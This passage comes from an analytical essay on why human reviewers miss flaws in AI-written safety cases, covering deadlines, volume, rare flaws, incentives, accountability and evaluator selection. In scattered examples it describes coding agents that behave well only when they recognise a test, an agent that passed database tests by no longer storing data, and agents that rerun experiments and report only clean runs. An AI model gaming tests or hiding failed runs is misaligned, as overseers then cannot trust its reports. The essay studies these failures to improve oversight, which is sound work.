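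Researchers could measure that difference by having the same AI write safety cases for pairs of systems, one known to be safe and the other unsafe. One such pair is the two coding agents in the experiment proposed earlier, one of which behaves well only when it recognises a test. If reviewers accepted 95% of the cases for safe systems and 76% of those for unsafe ones, the company would know that their approval is only weak evidence that a system is safe.

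The researchers could also change an important fact and leave the rest of the text alone. For instance, they could give some reviewers a version in which a linked transcript shows the agent deleting another team's file. A single violation defeats the claim, so reviewers who are following the evidence should become much less confident. If they remain just as confident, something else in the document must be persuading them. This test can't detect a false assumption that affects all the evidence, because reviewers could respond sensibly to every fact they see and still reach the wrong conclusion.

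### Details that help a reviewer check

Researchers do not seem to have tested which details best help safety reviewers find flaws. The maze experiments suggest that useful details make a check take less effort and also make it likely to reveal the flaw. Which details do this depends on the flaw.

Raw logs are the most complete record, but they take the longest to read. They are much more useful if a program can search them. A short script could find every file the agent changed that wasn't on the task's list of allowed files. The reviewer would then have to check the script and that list instead of 2,000 grades.

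Like the highlighted path, links to evidence add no information but save the reviewer from searching. Their weakness is that the AI chooses which evidence to link to. If it links to a typical clean transcript, she learns almost nothing about the other 1,999. Links to the 14 transcripts that the grader was unsure about would be more useful because a missed violation is more likely to be among them.

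A flaw in the test itself may not show up in either the logs or the links. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent that had to speed up a database. The agent's version was six times faster and passed every correctness test, but it no longer stored the data. The test data were predictable, so the program regenerated them on request. A log would have shown only a long list of passed tests. A reviewer who read "this version assumes that the stored values are predictable" would have seen the problem immediately.

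Krentsel and colleagues recommend that developers write down important assumptions, monitor whether they still hold and record how they change. They support this with examples but did not test whether it helps reviewers. But an AI can list only the assumptions it identifies, and an agent that has found a way to cheat a test may leave out the one that would reveal the cheating.

Sankaran and Banerjee (2026), in *We Ran a Research Sprint with AI*, likewise propose that research tools should let colleagues inspect assumptions and intermediate evidence. They base the idea on a 100-minute pilot with 12 researchers, in which one team received an AI-written summary so full of unexplained acronyms that some members struggled to understand it. They present their proposals as hypotheses for others to test.

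Failed runs matter because AI agents can easily repeat an experiment in the hope of a luckier result, as some did in the Anthropic experiment on automated research. Suppose the coding agent alters files outside its task once in every 500 tasks, so the claim of fewer than one in 500 is false. A single run of 2,000 tasks would have a 1.8% chance of containing no violations, but if an AI system did 40 such runs, the chance of at least one clean run would be 52%. The clean run would look exactly like the evidence in the draft, and every transcript in it would be genuine. If the draft included the number of runs, the reviewer would know to ask for the other 39, which would contain about 160 violations.

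## Time pressure and the volume of material

A reviewer who can spot a flaw may still miss it because she has too little time for each document, because she has too many documents, or because flaws are so rare that she stops expecting one. These causes need different remedies, though people tend to call them all "time pressure".

Suppose a reviewer normally receives ten AI-written test reports, two of them flawed, and spends two hours on each. The catch rates below are invented:

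| Situation | Reports | Hours per report | Flawed reports | Share of flaws she catches | Flawed reports accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 10 | 2 | 2 | 80% | 0.4 |
| Short deadline | 10 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 0.8 |
| Large volume | 20 | 1 | 4 | 60% | 1.6 |
| Rare flaws | 200 | 2 | 2 | 60% | 0.8 |

A short deadline lowers the share of flaws a reviewer catches. A large volume of reports also lowers that share, and it includes more flawed reports. When flaws are rare, a reviewer with two hours for each report may still read less attentively after a hundred sound ones. More time would help with a short deadline or a large volume, but it might not help her notice rare flaws.

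### Pathologists with ten seconds

Siddique's model of the competence shadow includes a loss from shortened schedules, but the size of that loss is a guess. Some measurements come from pathology. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 people who work in the field, 25 of them pathologists, to estimate what percentage of the cells in an image were tumour cells. They judged 20 images without AI and, two weeks later, judged the same images with an AI system's estimate on the screen. In each round, half of the images had a ten-second limit.

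Average reliance on the AI was 0.48 without the time limit and 0.54 with it, a statistically significant difference. The measure is a variant of the weight of advice that ignores the direction of a change:

reliance = |final − first| / (|final − advice| + |final − first|)

The two formulas agree for anyone who moves part of the way towards the advice. The reviewer who cut her risk estimate from 20% to 8% after seeing an AI estimate of 4% scores 0.75 on both. If she had raised her estimate to 28% instead, her weight of advice would be −0.5, but this measure would give 0.25, as if she had partly followed the AI. The measure also counts ordinary inconsistency as reliance, because a pathologist who ignored the AI would rarely give the same estimate two weeks later.

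A second analysis, which did take direction into account, gave the AI's estimate a weight of 0.41 without the time limit and 0.48 with it. But nobody judged the images twice without AI, so neither analysis shows how much people's estimates would have changed without it.

The advice was a mixture of good and bad. The AI was highly accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest. Its estimate was closer to the truth than the person's own first estimate in 297 cases and further away in 234. Relying on it slightly more was therefore not obviously a mistake, and average accuracy did not clearly suffer:

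| Average error, in percentage points | No time limit | Ten seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Working alone | 13.55 | 15.29 |
| With AI | 11.74 | 12.23 |

The time limit made people significantly less accurate when they worked alone. With AI, the drop in accuracy was smaller and not statistically significant. Some of the improvement with AI may come from practice, because everyone used AI in the second round.

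Average accuracy can hide cases in which the AI did harm. One kind of genetic test needs a sample with at least 25% tumour cells. Rosbach and colleagues counted how often people judged correctly on their own whether a sample met this threshold, then switched to the wrong answer after wrong advice from the AI. This happened in 19 of 280 judgements (about 7%) both with and without the time limit. Across both conditions, the AI's advice led people to abandon 38 correct answers and to correct only 29 wrong ones.

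The 19 mistakes made under the time limit were larger, averaging 27.8 points compared with 19.4 without it. Rosbach and colleagues conclude that time pressure made automation bias more severe, though not more frequent. But there were few cases and the errors varied widely, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

More experienced participants relied less on the AI. Each step up a four-step experience scale was associated with a 0.06 lower reliance score, the same size as the increase under the time limit. This could protect experts from bad advice or lead them to ignore good advice.

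Judging an image in ten seconds is very different from judging a 60-page draft in two days. Rosbach and colleagues point out that pathologists usually feel pressed by the number of samples waiting, not by a countdown. They report that people relied on automation more under time pressure in some earlier experiments and less in others.

### Deadlines and confirmation

A deadline might also change what a reviewer looks for. If she is short of time, she may check only that the coding agent does what the draft describes, and not try anything the draft leaves out. An experiment in Finland tested for this kind of confirmation bias in 42 master's students, most of whom had almost no experience of software testing. The students designed tests for a music app from a written description of its features. Half had 30 minutes and regular reminders of the time left, while the others had 60 minutes.

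The researchers separated tests that confirmed something in the description from tests of situations it didn't mention, such as a change in the user's location during a trip. Every student covered a larger share of the possible confirming tests than of the others. Time pressure had no significant effect on this imbalance. If anything, students who had an hour favored confirming tests slightly more. The shorter limit did make students feel more rushed, with a median time pressure rating of 83 out of 100, compared with 55 in the other group.

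With 21 students in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only a large effect. Even when they had an hour, the students wrote so few tests of unmentioned situations that time pressure could hardly reduce the number. They did not use AI, but the result still gives no reason to expect that a longer deadline alone would make an inexperienced reviewer search for hazards that a draft omits.

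### Who benefits from extra time

Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026), in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, varied both the deadline and when people could use AI. Their 393 online participants played members of a city council deciding whether to accept a company's offer to deal with water pollution it had caused. They had seven documents, some irrelevant or untrustworthy, and either 10 or 30 minutes to write an essay defending their decision. Depending on their group, they could ask a chatbot about the documents during the first third of the time, during the final third, throughout, or not at all. Essays earned points for valid arguments, references to the documents and comments on their trustworthiness, and lost points for errors.

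| Access to AI | Score with 10 minutes | Score with 30 minutes | Gain from extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| First third | 3.80 | 4.51 | 0.71 |
| Throughout | 3.49 | 4.71 | 1.22 |
| Final third | 1.86 | 5.77 | 3.91 |
| None | 2.75 | 5.76 | 3.01 |

With 10 minutes, people who had AI from the start wrote significantly better essays than those who got it late, but their lead over people without AI could be due to chance. With 30 minutes, the order reversed, though no difference between the four groups was statistically significant. Zhi and colleagues write in their abstract that early access "impaired" performance when people had enough time, but that claim is too strong for the essay results. There is better evidence that extra time helped people much more if they began without AI.

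Among people who had 30 minutes, those with AI throughout could afterwards summarise about two of the seven documents, compared with three for those without AI. Those with AI throughout also judged the trustworthiness of 34% of the documents correctly, compared with 44% for those without, although Zhi and colleagues advise caution about this difference.

The chatbot was not set up to give wrong answers, and when the researchers tested it, they found no cases where it misrepresented a document. The experiment therefore measured how well people reasoned, not how many false statements they accepted. If the same pattern holds in safety review, a company that extended the two-day review to four days but still gave reviewers the draft on Monday morning would gain less from the extra time than it expected.

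In a programming experiment by Padmakumar and colleagues, developers with one hour reused AI output directly in about 26% of their interactions and rejected it in 16%. Developers with four hours reused it directly in 12% and rejected it in 23%. This is weak independent evidence that deadlines cause over-reliance, because each group had only 20 developers and the researchers took it as established that time pressure increases reliance, using the two deadlines to test their new measure.

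### More than people can read

A growing volume of material can shorten each review even if nobody sets a shorter deadline or decides that less time is enough. If a reviewer has 16 hours for 32 reports, she can spend half an hour on each. If AI doubles the number of reports, she has 15 minutes for each.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) describes a company that set its developers a target of doubling their output with AI. Ten months after the announcement, the number of pull requests (proposed changes to the code) per developer had nearly doubled, and each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. Automated review soon covered more of the changes than human review did, and the people still reviewing increasingly approved changes without comment.

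This evidence comes from real work, but at only one company, where developers chose when and how much to use AI. An approval without comment may mean that the reviewer barely looked, that the change was good, or that an automated reviewer had already raised the only problem. The study shows that more code can change how people review it, but the silent approvals don't measure how many additional errors got through.

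Sankaran and Banerjee saw a similar problem in their 100-minute pilot, in which three teams of four researchers each tried to write an empirical paper with AI tools. They call it a "consumption bottleneck": the tools produced material faster than a team could read it closely enough to catch a serious mistake. During the session, one participant complained of having "No time to consume AI generated results and make knowledgeable decisions on it".

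Observers logged 33 uses of AI. The teams accepted one output as it was and modified five, but the observers recorded no decision about the other 27. People may have decided privately, or the observers may have been too busy to record every decision, so this doesn't show that the teams used those 27 outputs unchecked.

The teams' comments and decisions are more informative. Two admitted pushing ahead instead of vetting the material, and one decided after about half an hour not to use AI to design its experiment. When Sankaran and Banerjee asked the teams what they would change, all three wanted to work through the stages in sequence instead of in parallel, and none asked for a stronger model.

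The pilot was small and drew all its participants from one organisation. It had no comparison group, so teams without AI might have felt just as rushed. It also combined a large volume of material with a very short deadline, and teams given a week might have read everything.

### When flaws are rare

Most research on rare errors uses visual search, in which people look for a target such as a weapon in an X-ray image of a bag. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Trained radiologists and airport screeners are also more likely to miss rare targets, according to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*.

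Flaws in safety evidence may be even rarer. A single violation among the coding agent's 2,000 transcripts is a rate of 0.05%. At five minutes each, reading them all would take the reviewer about 167 hours, or a month of work. If she still had a 30% chance of missing the violation, she would be equally likely to accept a false claim.

One explanation is that people adjust to what they expect. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) studies this as a shift in the criterion, the amount of evidence someone needs before reporting a target. In a safety review, the shift would be a lower threshold for accepting claims. Some of that shift is reasonable. In the earlier example, where 20% of claims were flawed, the best threshold was a likelihood ratio of 2.5. If only 1% are flawed, it falls to about 0.1, so the reviewer should accept even some claims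 that look doubtful. But if accepting a flawed claim is 1,000 times as bad as rejecting a sound one, rather than ten times, the best threshold at that same 1% rate is about 10, and a reviewer who has relaxed because flaws are rare will be far too lenient.

People may also stop paying attention. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials and tracked how often their minds wandered. They attribute most misses of rare targets to mind wandering. A stricter threshold wouldn't help a reviewer who has read a page without taking it in.

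Making people slow down does not seem to solve the problem either. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts by Wolfe and colleagues to help people detect rare targets, including forcing them to respond more slowly and having two people search together. The only method that worked was to insert short periods in which targets were common and people learned whether they had been right. This method also led people to report more targets that weren't there.

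Combining several people's judgements can fail too. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) reports experiments in which people labelled images. Pooling their answers usually reduced errors, but it didn't reduce misses when only 10% of the images contained a target. In one experiment, individuals missed more than half of these rare targets, and a majority vote can't correct an error that most of the voters make. If three reviewers each independently miss 60% of flaws, a majority vote misses 65%. If one objection is enough to block approval, they miss 22%, but they also block more sound material.

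None of these experiments used transcripts or safety arguments. Someone searching an X-ray usually knows what a weapon looks like and decides within seconds, whereas a safety reviewer reads for minutes and may not know what form a flaw will take. The reviewer could therefore miss more. But she also has specialist knowledge and a strong reason to take a single violation seriously, so the laboratory percentages are not estimates of her error rate.

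### Forty reports in ten hours

When a reviewer can't read everything properly, the outcome depends partly on what happens to the material she hasn't read. Suppose 40 AI-written reports arrive, four of them flawed, and she has ten hours. She could skim them all at 15 minutes each and catch 30% of the flaws. Or she could choose ten at random, spend an hour on each, and catch 80% of the flaws in those ten. Assume that she never rejects a sound report by mistake. On average, the results are:

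| What she does | Flawed reports caught | Flawed reports accepted | Sound reports held back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skims all 40 | 1.2 | 2.8 | 0 |
| Checks ten, accepts the other 30 unread | 0.8 | 3.2 | 0 |
| Checks ten, holds back the other 30 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 27 |

Ten reports chosen at random contain one of the four flawed reports on average, and she catches it 80% of the time. The other three are among the 30 she hasn't read. If the company accepts unread reports, an average of 3.2 flawed reports pass, so checking ten carefully is slightly worse than skimming all 40. If the company holds unread reports back, an average of only 0.2 pass. She does the same work in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from how the company treats unread reports.

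The rule matters even more if one flawed report is enough to make a safety case wrong. The chance that at least one flawed report gets through is more than 99% if she skims, or if she checks ten and the company accepts the rest. It falls to about 19% if the company holds the rest back.

She can also improve the result by choosing which reports to check. If unread reports are accepted, her ten would have to contain 1.5 flawed reports on average, instead of one, to do as well as skimming. Choosing the reports that the AI grader graded with the least confidence might achieve that, if low confidence is a good guide to its mistakes.

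Skimming has an advantage if all four flaws have the same cause, such as a faulty grading script, because finding one would lead her to the others. If she catches or misses each flaw independently, she has a 76% chance of noticing at least one by skimming and a 60% chance by checking ten reports. But a flaw that is hard to see when skimming one report will probably be hard to see in all four, which would reduce the benefit of skimming.

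Holding back the 30 unread reports delays 27 sound ones, on average. At ten hours a week, she would need three more weeks to check all 30. If 40 new reports arrive every week, the backlog grows by 30 a week until the company hires reviewers, produces fewer reports or relaxes the rule. A company with a release date to meet may prefer to record a 15-minute skim as a completed review.

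## Reviewers' motives, incentives and accountability

A reviewer who skims a report for 15 minutes may be short of time, may not care much whether she is right, or may want the system to pass. An accuracy motive is the wish to reach the right answer, whatever it is, and mainly affects how much she checks. A directional motive is the wish to reach a particular answer, and it affects which evidence she checks closely. A company can strengthen her accuracy motive by paying her for right answers or making her justify her decisions, but neither necessarily removes a directional motive.

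### The same 16 hours spent differently

Suppose the file on the coding agent in the two-day review contains 16 pieces of evidence. Eight, such as clean test runs, suggest that the agent is safe, and eight, such as transcripts that a monitor flagged, suggest that it isn't. Two pieces on each side are flawed. Checking a piece takes two hours and always reveals any flaw in it.

One reviewer wants the launch to go ahead, so she starts with the unfavourable evidence, hoping to find reasons to dismiss it. Another expects the agent to be unsafe and starts with the favourable evidence. Both throw out whatever turns out to be flawed. On average, this is what they have left:

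| Hours spent | Reviewer who wants the launch | Reviewer who expects danger |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 favourable, 8 unfavourable | 8 favourable, 8 unfavourable |
| 8 | 8 favourable, 7 unfavourable | 7 favourable, 8 unfavourable |
| 16 | 8 favourable, 6 unfavourable | 6 favourable, 8 unfavourable |
| 32 | 6 favourable, 6 unfavourable | 6 favourable, 6 unfavourable |

After two days, the reviewers have opposite views of the agent, although they worked equally hard and every piece of evidence they rejected was flawed. More effort at first widens the gap, which grows between 8 and 16 hours and closes only when they start checking the evidence they like. A bonus for working harder would therefore help only if they had time to check the evidence on both sides, or if it also changed where they started.

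Expecting a result is different from wanting it. A reviewer who has seen an earlier version of the agent tamper with files has good reason to suspect a clean result and check it first. Another reviewer may want the agent to launch because she spent a year building it, but her wish has no bearing on which evidence is flawed.

### Having to justify a decision

Much of the research on accountability and automation bias comes from simulated cockpits. Skitka's *Automation* describes an experiment in which 80 students kept a simulated aircraft on target while watching gauges and a map. Half had an automated aid that announced events and recommended actions. The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events, and students who had it missed 41% of those six on average, compared with 3% for students without it. Students also followed 65% of the aid's six wrong instructions, even though they knew the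 aid was fallible and the gauges were always right. The aid still improved their performance overall, so removing it would not have been a good remedy.

Accountability seems to reduce such errors, at least among students. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found in 2000 that accountable people made fewer errors of both kinds, according to Wilkins (2019) in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students identified targets in a simulated combat task with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the 60% aid made more errors, but the difference disappeared among those who were accountable for their performance.

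Results for professionals are less encouraging. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues gave pilots experienced with computerised cockpits flight scenarios in which the automation sometimes failed. Making pilots accountable had no significant effect on their performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable did check the automation more, but the researchers found this only in a later analysis, and careful pilots may be more likely both to feel accountable and to check. Pilots, and perhaps safety engineers, may already feel so responsible that an experimenter's demand adds little.

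Reviewers' judgements can also depend on whom they answer to. Wilkins cites a review by Lerner and Tetlock (1999), which found that accountability usually helps most when people learn about it before they decide and don't know what their audience thinks. If they know the audience's view, they can prepare to defend the answer it wants. Aghazadeh and colleagues similarly argue that anticipating a third party's preferences can sometimes lead managers to make worse decisions. Accountability can thus turn a motive to be accurate into a motive to reach a particular conclusion. If a reviewer must defend her decision to a vice-president who she knows wants the launch, she has a reason to check the unfavourable evidence first.

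OpenAI's guidelines create both kinds of pressure. The team member who writes the dissent has a reason to look for flaws in the argument, but she might delay her own colleagues' run, and she may know what the leaders who will read her dissent hope to hear.

Wilkins also points out that nobody knows how long the effects of accountability last, because most experiments are short. His own experiment had 40 participants, who played a computer game with an automated partner. Half expected an interview afterwards, while the others believed nobody was collecting data. The groups differed in how many resources they shared and in their scores, even without an authority figure present. They did not differ significantly in how prepared they felt to justify their decisions, so it isn't clear that expecting an interview made people feel more accountable.

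### Who answers for an AI-written document

Accountability can't affect reviewers who don't know they are responsible for a document. TRADESAFE, which sells workplace safety equipment, sponsored a September 2026 survey of 514 US workers in fields such as manufacturing, construction and warehousing. The survey covered AI-written workplace safety documents, such as instructions for shutting down a machine before repairing it. Only 18% of the workers said their workplace had a formal policy on who is accountable for errors in such documents, according to Human Resources Director's *Does anyone answer for AI errors in safety procedures?* (2026).

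People's accounts of review depended heavily on their jobs:

| Role | Share who reported independent review of AI-written documents |
|---|---|
| Company leaders | 74% |
| Supervisors and managers | 52% |
| Frontline workers | 36% |
| Safety professionals | 23% |

TRADESAFE's vice-president, Herbert Post, suggests that leaders may assume somebody has checked a document when the people closest to the work know that nobody has. That is possible, but the survey recorded people's beliefs about reviews, not how often reviews took place. Leaders may also know about reviews that others don't see, or may want their company to look good. EHS Today's *Is AI Causing Safety Errors?* (2026) covers the same survey and states the last result in reverse, saying that 77% of safety professionals "do not report independent review". Some of that 77% may not know whether a review took place.

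The survey's figures on harm are weaker still. About 36% of respondents said they had seen a faulty AI-generated safety document, and 20% said they had seen a bad outcome linked to such an error, most often a near miss. Nobody checked the documents or investigated the incidents, and the survey has no comparable rate for human-written documents. The sponsor may also benefit if companies worry more about safety.

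The survey included a randomised experiment in which respondents read about a faulty procedure written by a person, drafted by an AI and reviewed by someone, or drafted by an AI without review. When the procedure led to a serious injury, 56% of those who read about the unreviewed AI draft blamed company leaders or the safety department, compared with 49% for the human-written version and 39% for the reviewed AI draft. If the three groups were about equal in size, the difference between 56% and 39% is unlikely to be due to chance, but the difference between 56% and 49% could be.

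The document was wrong in every version, so the reviewer in the second version had missed the error. The review still reduced the share of people who blamed leaders or the safety department. If investigators and the public react the same way, a company's leaders benefit from having a review on file even when the reviewer finds no errors, and some of the blame may shift to the reviewer.

### Paying people to be right

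Money can strengthen the accuracy motive, but people may still rely on AI when their own judgement is better. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, explain why with a model that adds pay to the cost-benefit account of checking. A person who wants to maximise her reward accepts the AI's answer without working out her own if:

chance the AI is right ≥ chance she would be right − effort / (reward for a right answer + penalty for a wrong one)

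Suppose the reviewer would be right 80% of the time and the AI 75%. Being right gains her the equivalent of ten hours of her time, being wrong loses her ten, and working out the answer takes two. Those two hours are 10% of the 20-hour difference between being right and being wrong. This lowers the accuracy she requires of the AI by 10 percentage points, from 80% to 70%, so she accepts its answer even though she would be more accurate on her own. To remove this bias, the company could pay her a bonus for each right answer she reaches herself. The bonus would have to equal her effort divided by her chance of being right, which is 2 / 0.8, or 2.5 hours' worth.

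Holstein and colleagues tested such bonuses with 180 online participants, who had five minutes to identify what was in up to 30 distorted images. For each image, they saw an AI's answer and its confidence, and chose whether to accept the answer or solve the task themselves. All three pay schemes had the same maximum payout:

| Pay for a right answer | AI answers accepted outright | Overall accuracy | Accuracy on images that people judge better than the AI |
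|---|---|---|---|
| 6p | 50.5% | 64.3% | 49.9% |
| 3p, plus 3p if the person solved it | 13.0% | 63.2% | 48.2% |
| 3p, plus 6p if the person solved it when the AI was unsure | 19.9% | 65.3% | 57.3% |

Both bonuses greatly reduced reliance on the AI, including on images where the AI was better than people. The flat bonus also lowered accuracy slightly. Some participants who received it chose to solve an image themselves, then entered the AI's answer to collect the bonus. After choosing to solve an image, people on the flat bonus gave the AI's answer 45% of the time, compared with 17% without a bonus. A matching answer may be honest agreement, but several participants admitted to copying the AI's answer for the money.

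The targeted bonus seems to have worked better, but the evidence for this is weaker than Holstein and colleagues suggest. The difference in overall accuracy was only 0.09 standard deviations. With 60 people in each group, a difference that small would normally produce a t-value of about 0.5, far below the 2 or so needed for statistical significance. Holstein and colleagues report 5.04, perhaps because of how they weighted people who completed more images. The drop in reliance is large enough that this problem doesn't cast doubt on it.

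A safety team would struggle to copy either bonus. A company can't pay for right answers until it knows them, and it may take years to find out whether a claim about a future system was true. Holstein and colleagues expect difficulties where outcomes take a long time to appear or staff have fixed salaries. A company could pay reviewers for finding errors it had planted in the evidence, but they might then look mainly for the kinds of error it plants. If it paid for each check reported, reviewers could do what the participants did and collect the money by agreeing with the AI and calling that a check.

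Payment had a modest effect even when the AI was almost always wrong. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, ran five experiments with 3,132 people, who answered six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform. They could always say that they didn't know. The researchers chose questions that their AI system nearly always got wrong. In one experiment, some participants earned 10 cents for each right answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one, with a reminder before every question:

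| | Said "I don't know" | Answered correctly | AI requests, out of six |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, no payment | 32% | 28% | – |
| No AI, payment | 41% | 27% | – |
| AI available, no payment | 2% | 11% | 5.27 |
| AI available, payment | 8% | 16% | 4.53 |

An answer was worth giving only if it was at least 50% likely to be right. Paid participants with access to AI were right far less than half the time, so they would have earned more by saying "I don't know" every time. They probably didn't realise this. In another of the experiments, access to AI raised paid participants' average confidence from 38 to 74 out of 100.

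Marcoccia and colleagues predicted that payment would make people say "I don't know" more often, but that AI would weaken this effect. The data didn't support the second prediction. When payment had an effect, it was about as large with AI as without it, and much smaller than the effect of AI itself. The results were similar when the AI's answer appeared automatically.

A safety reviewer who can't tell whether a claim is true should be able to say "I don't know" and leave it unresolved. But the experiment made this unusually hard, because participants could not check the AI's answers and had only a few cents at stake. A reviewer who has access to the logs and knows how often the grader is wrong would have better reasons to leave a claim unresolved.

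Shaw and Nave found a larger improvement when they combined payment with feedback. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, 1,372 people worked on puzzles that test whether people stop to reflect. They could consult an AI system that the researchers had secretly set to be right or wrong. In the first experiment, accuracy rose by 25 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 15 when it was wrong, compared with people who had no AI. In the third experiment, some people were paid for each correct answer and told whether they had been right. The share who rejected wrong advice rose from 20% to 42%, according to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*, so more than half still accepted it. Because the same people received both payment and feedback, the experiment can't show which of them helped. If it was the feedback, safety reviewers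 would benefit less, because they seldom learn whether they were right.

A bonus can also help with hard cases without noticeably improving average accuracy. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), a bonus for accuracy raised unassisted human raters' accuracy from 67.3% to 68.9%, a difference that could be due to chance. On cases where the AI model was wrong, their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 67.1%, which was just statistically significant. Among raters with AI assistance, accuracy was slightly lower with the bonus, but not significantly. These results give a company little reason to expect that higher pay will make reviewers better at using AI help.

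### Attitudes to thinking and to AI

People differ in how motivated they are to think hard, a trait psychologists call "need for cognition". *To Trust or to Think* (2021) tested cognitive forcing functions, which are interface features meant to make people think before they accept an AI's advice. The features reduced over-reliance more than simple explanations did, but participants still accepted some wrong predictions when they would have done better without AI. People with a high need for cognition benefited most, so a company that introduced such features could give the most help to the reviewers who were already most inclined to think hard.

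People who dislike thinking may also expect too much from AI. In *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction*, Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) asked one group of people to predict how long simple tasks would take and timed another group doing them. The predictions were accurate for people working alone, but tasks done with AI took almost a minute longer than predicted. Those who agreed more strongly with statements such as "thinking is not my idea of fun" expected AI to save more time. This was true of two statements from a longer questionnaire, so the link needs confirmation. If it holds for safety work, a reviewer who dislikes checking might hand a transcript to a second AI system to save time, then spend as long writing the request and reading the reply as checking the transcript would have taken.

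Prior views of AI seem to matter too. In Shaw and Nave's experiments, people who trusted AI more, and those with a lower need for cognition, followed its answers more readily, whether the answers were right or wrong. In Schilke and Reimann's earlier research on disclosure, people with positive views of AI lost less trust in someone who admitted using it. These results are consistent with a reviewer's general opinion of AI affecting how she judges a particular AI-written document, but neither line of research involved safety evidence. The results are also correlational, and people may trust AI because it has served them well. In that case, some of their extra reliance could be reasonable outside experiments that deliberately make the AI give wrong answers.

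### How an early belief changes the weight of later evidence

The best evidence on how beliefs affect a long review comes from an experiment at MITRE, a US research organisation. In *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses* (2004), Cheikes, Brown and colleagues asked 24 employees to assess what caused the 1989 explosion on the battleship USS Iowa. The cause is still disputed. The three possible explanations they were given were that a crewman rammed bags of gunpowder too hard, that friction caused a spark, and that the gun captain planted a device.

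Participants read 60 pieces of evidence in four rounds of 15. After each round, they divided 100 points among the three explanations by how likely they thought each was. They also rated how strongly each piece of evidence supported or contradicted each explanation. The researchers arranged the evidence so that the ramming and the planted device looked strongest early, while later evidence counted against them.

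The more points people had given an explanation, the more strongly they tended to rate the next round of evidence as favouring it, with a correlation of 0.31. They gave more weight to evidence that agreed with them, but they rarely mistook evidence against an explanation for evidence for it, or the reverse. This happened in only 14 of a possible 984 ratings. Cheikes and colleagues describe a similar result from 1989, in which army intelligence analysts usually recognised contradictory evidence but gave it less weight and sometimes suspected that the enemy had planted it.

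Small differences in how reviewers weigh evidence can add up. Suppose two reviewers each see four results that favour the coding agent's safety and four that count against it, and each result should double or halve the odds that the agent is safe. A fair reviewer who starts at 50% ends at 50%. If the reviewer who wants the launch gives the four unfavourable results half their proper weight, she ends at odds of 4 to 1, or 80%. If the reviewer who expects danger does the same to the favourable results, she ends at 20%. The two could agree on the direction of every result without discovering that they disagree because they weigh the results differently.

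The MITRE experiment doesn't fully establish that early beliefs caused the later ratings. Someone who generally finds mechanical explanations plausible might favour the friction theory from the start and rate all the evidence for it highly. Cheikes and colleagues also counted each person's nine pairs of ratings as separate observations, which makes the result look more certain than a sample of 24 people allows. The experiment tested prior belief, and nobody in it gained anything from a particular answer, so a reviewer whose bonus depends on a launch could be more biased or biased in a different way.

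Half of the participants used Analysis of Competing Hypotheses, a method in which they rated each piece of evidence against all three explanations in a grid as they read it. The method is meant to counter confirmation bias, which critics also suspect in the writers of safety cases. Among participants without professional experience of intelligence analysis, the correlation between belief and later ratings was 0.19 with the grid and 0.77 without it. Among the professionals, it was 0.30 with the grid and 0.18 without it, not a significant difference. Each group had only five or seven people, so the method may still help some professionals, but this experiment provides no evidence that it does.

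### When the developer chooses its evaluator

An outside evaluator can be unbiased and still give biased results if the developer chooses who does the evaluation. Suppose every available evaluator would approve 80% of safe systems and 20% of unsafe ones. The developer talks to three of them, learns what each would probably conclude, and hires one that would approve. If their judgements are independent and the developer predicts them correctly, the results are:

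| How the developer gets an evaluator | Safe systems approved | Unsafe systems approved | Chance that an approved system is safe, if half of all systems are |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone else assigns one at random | 80% | 20% | 80% |
| Developer picks from three | 99% | 49% | 67% |

If a developer could predict each evaluator's verdict and hire one that would approve its system, approval would be much weaker evidence, even if no evaluator changed its mind or lowered its standards. Developers can't predict verdicts that well, but they can read an evaluator's earlier reports to find out which methods it uses. An evaluator that wants to be hired again also has a motive to reach a favorable conclusion.

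Developers currently have much of the control over who reviews their systems. Internal reviewers work for the company whose system they judge. The outside teams that began working inside AI companies this autumn are more independent, but OpenAI chose the ones it works with. A public list of qualified assessors, such as the one that two California bills would create, would exclude unqualified evaluators, but a developer could still choose the most lenient assessor on the list unless somebody else made the choice.

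Who pays an evaluator matters, but even one that takes no money from a developer depends on it for access. Apollo Research's staff, for example, need OpenAI's monitoring systems and training checkpoints to do their work there. If they hope to return, they have a reason to avoid offending the company, even if someone else pays them. Evaluators can still criticise a developer they depend on. METR relied on Anthropic for data and publicly criticised the company's risk report. An evaluator may gain more from a reputation for independence than it loses by annoying one developer.

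Changing who pays can also create the opposite bias. An evaluator that earned a fee for every flaw it reported would have a reason to object to sound evidence. A fixed fee from a common fund, with somebody other than the developer assigning the work, would remove the financial reason to favour either conclusion. But it wouldn't give the evaluator much reason to work hard, because the fee would be the same for a careful review and a quick one. Someone would have to repeat a sample of the evaluations to check them, and would need the same access to the developer's records as the original evaluator.

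## Review procedures meant to correct these errors

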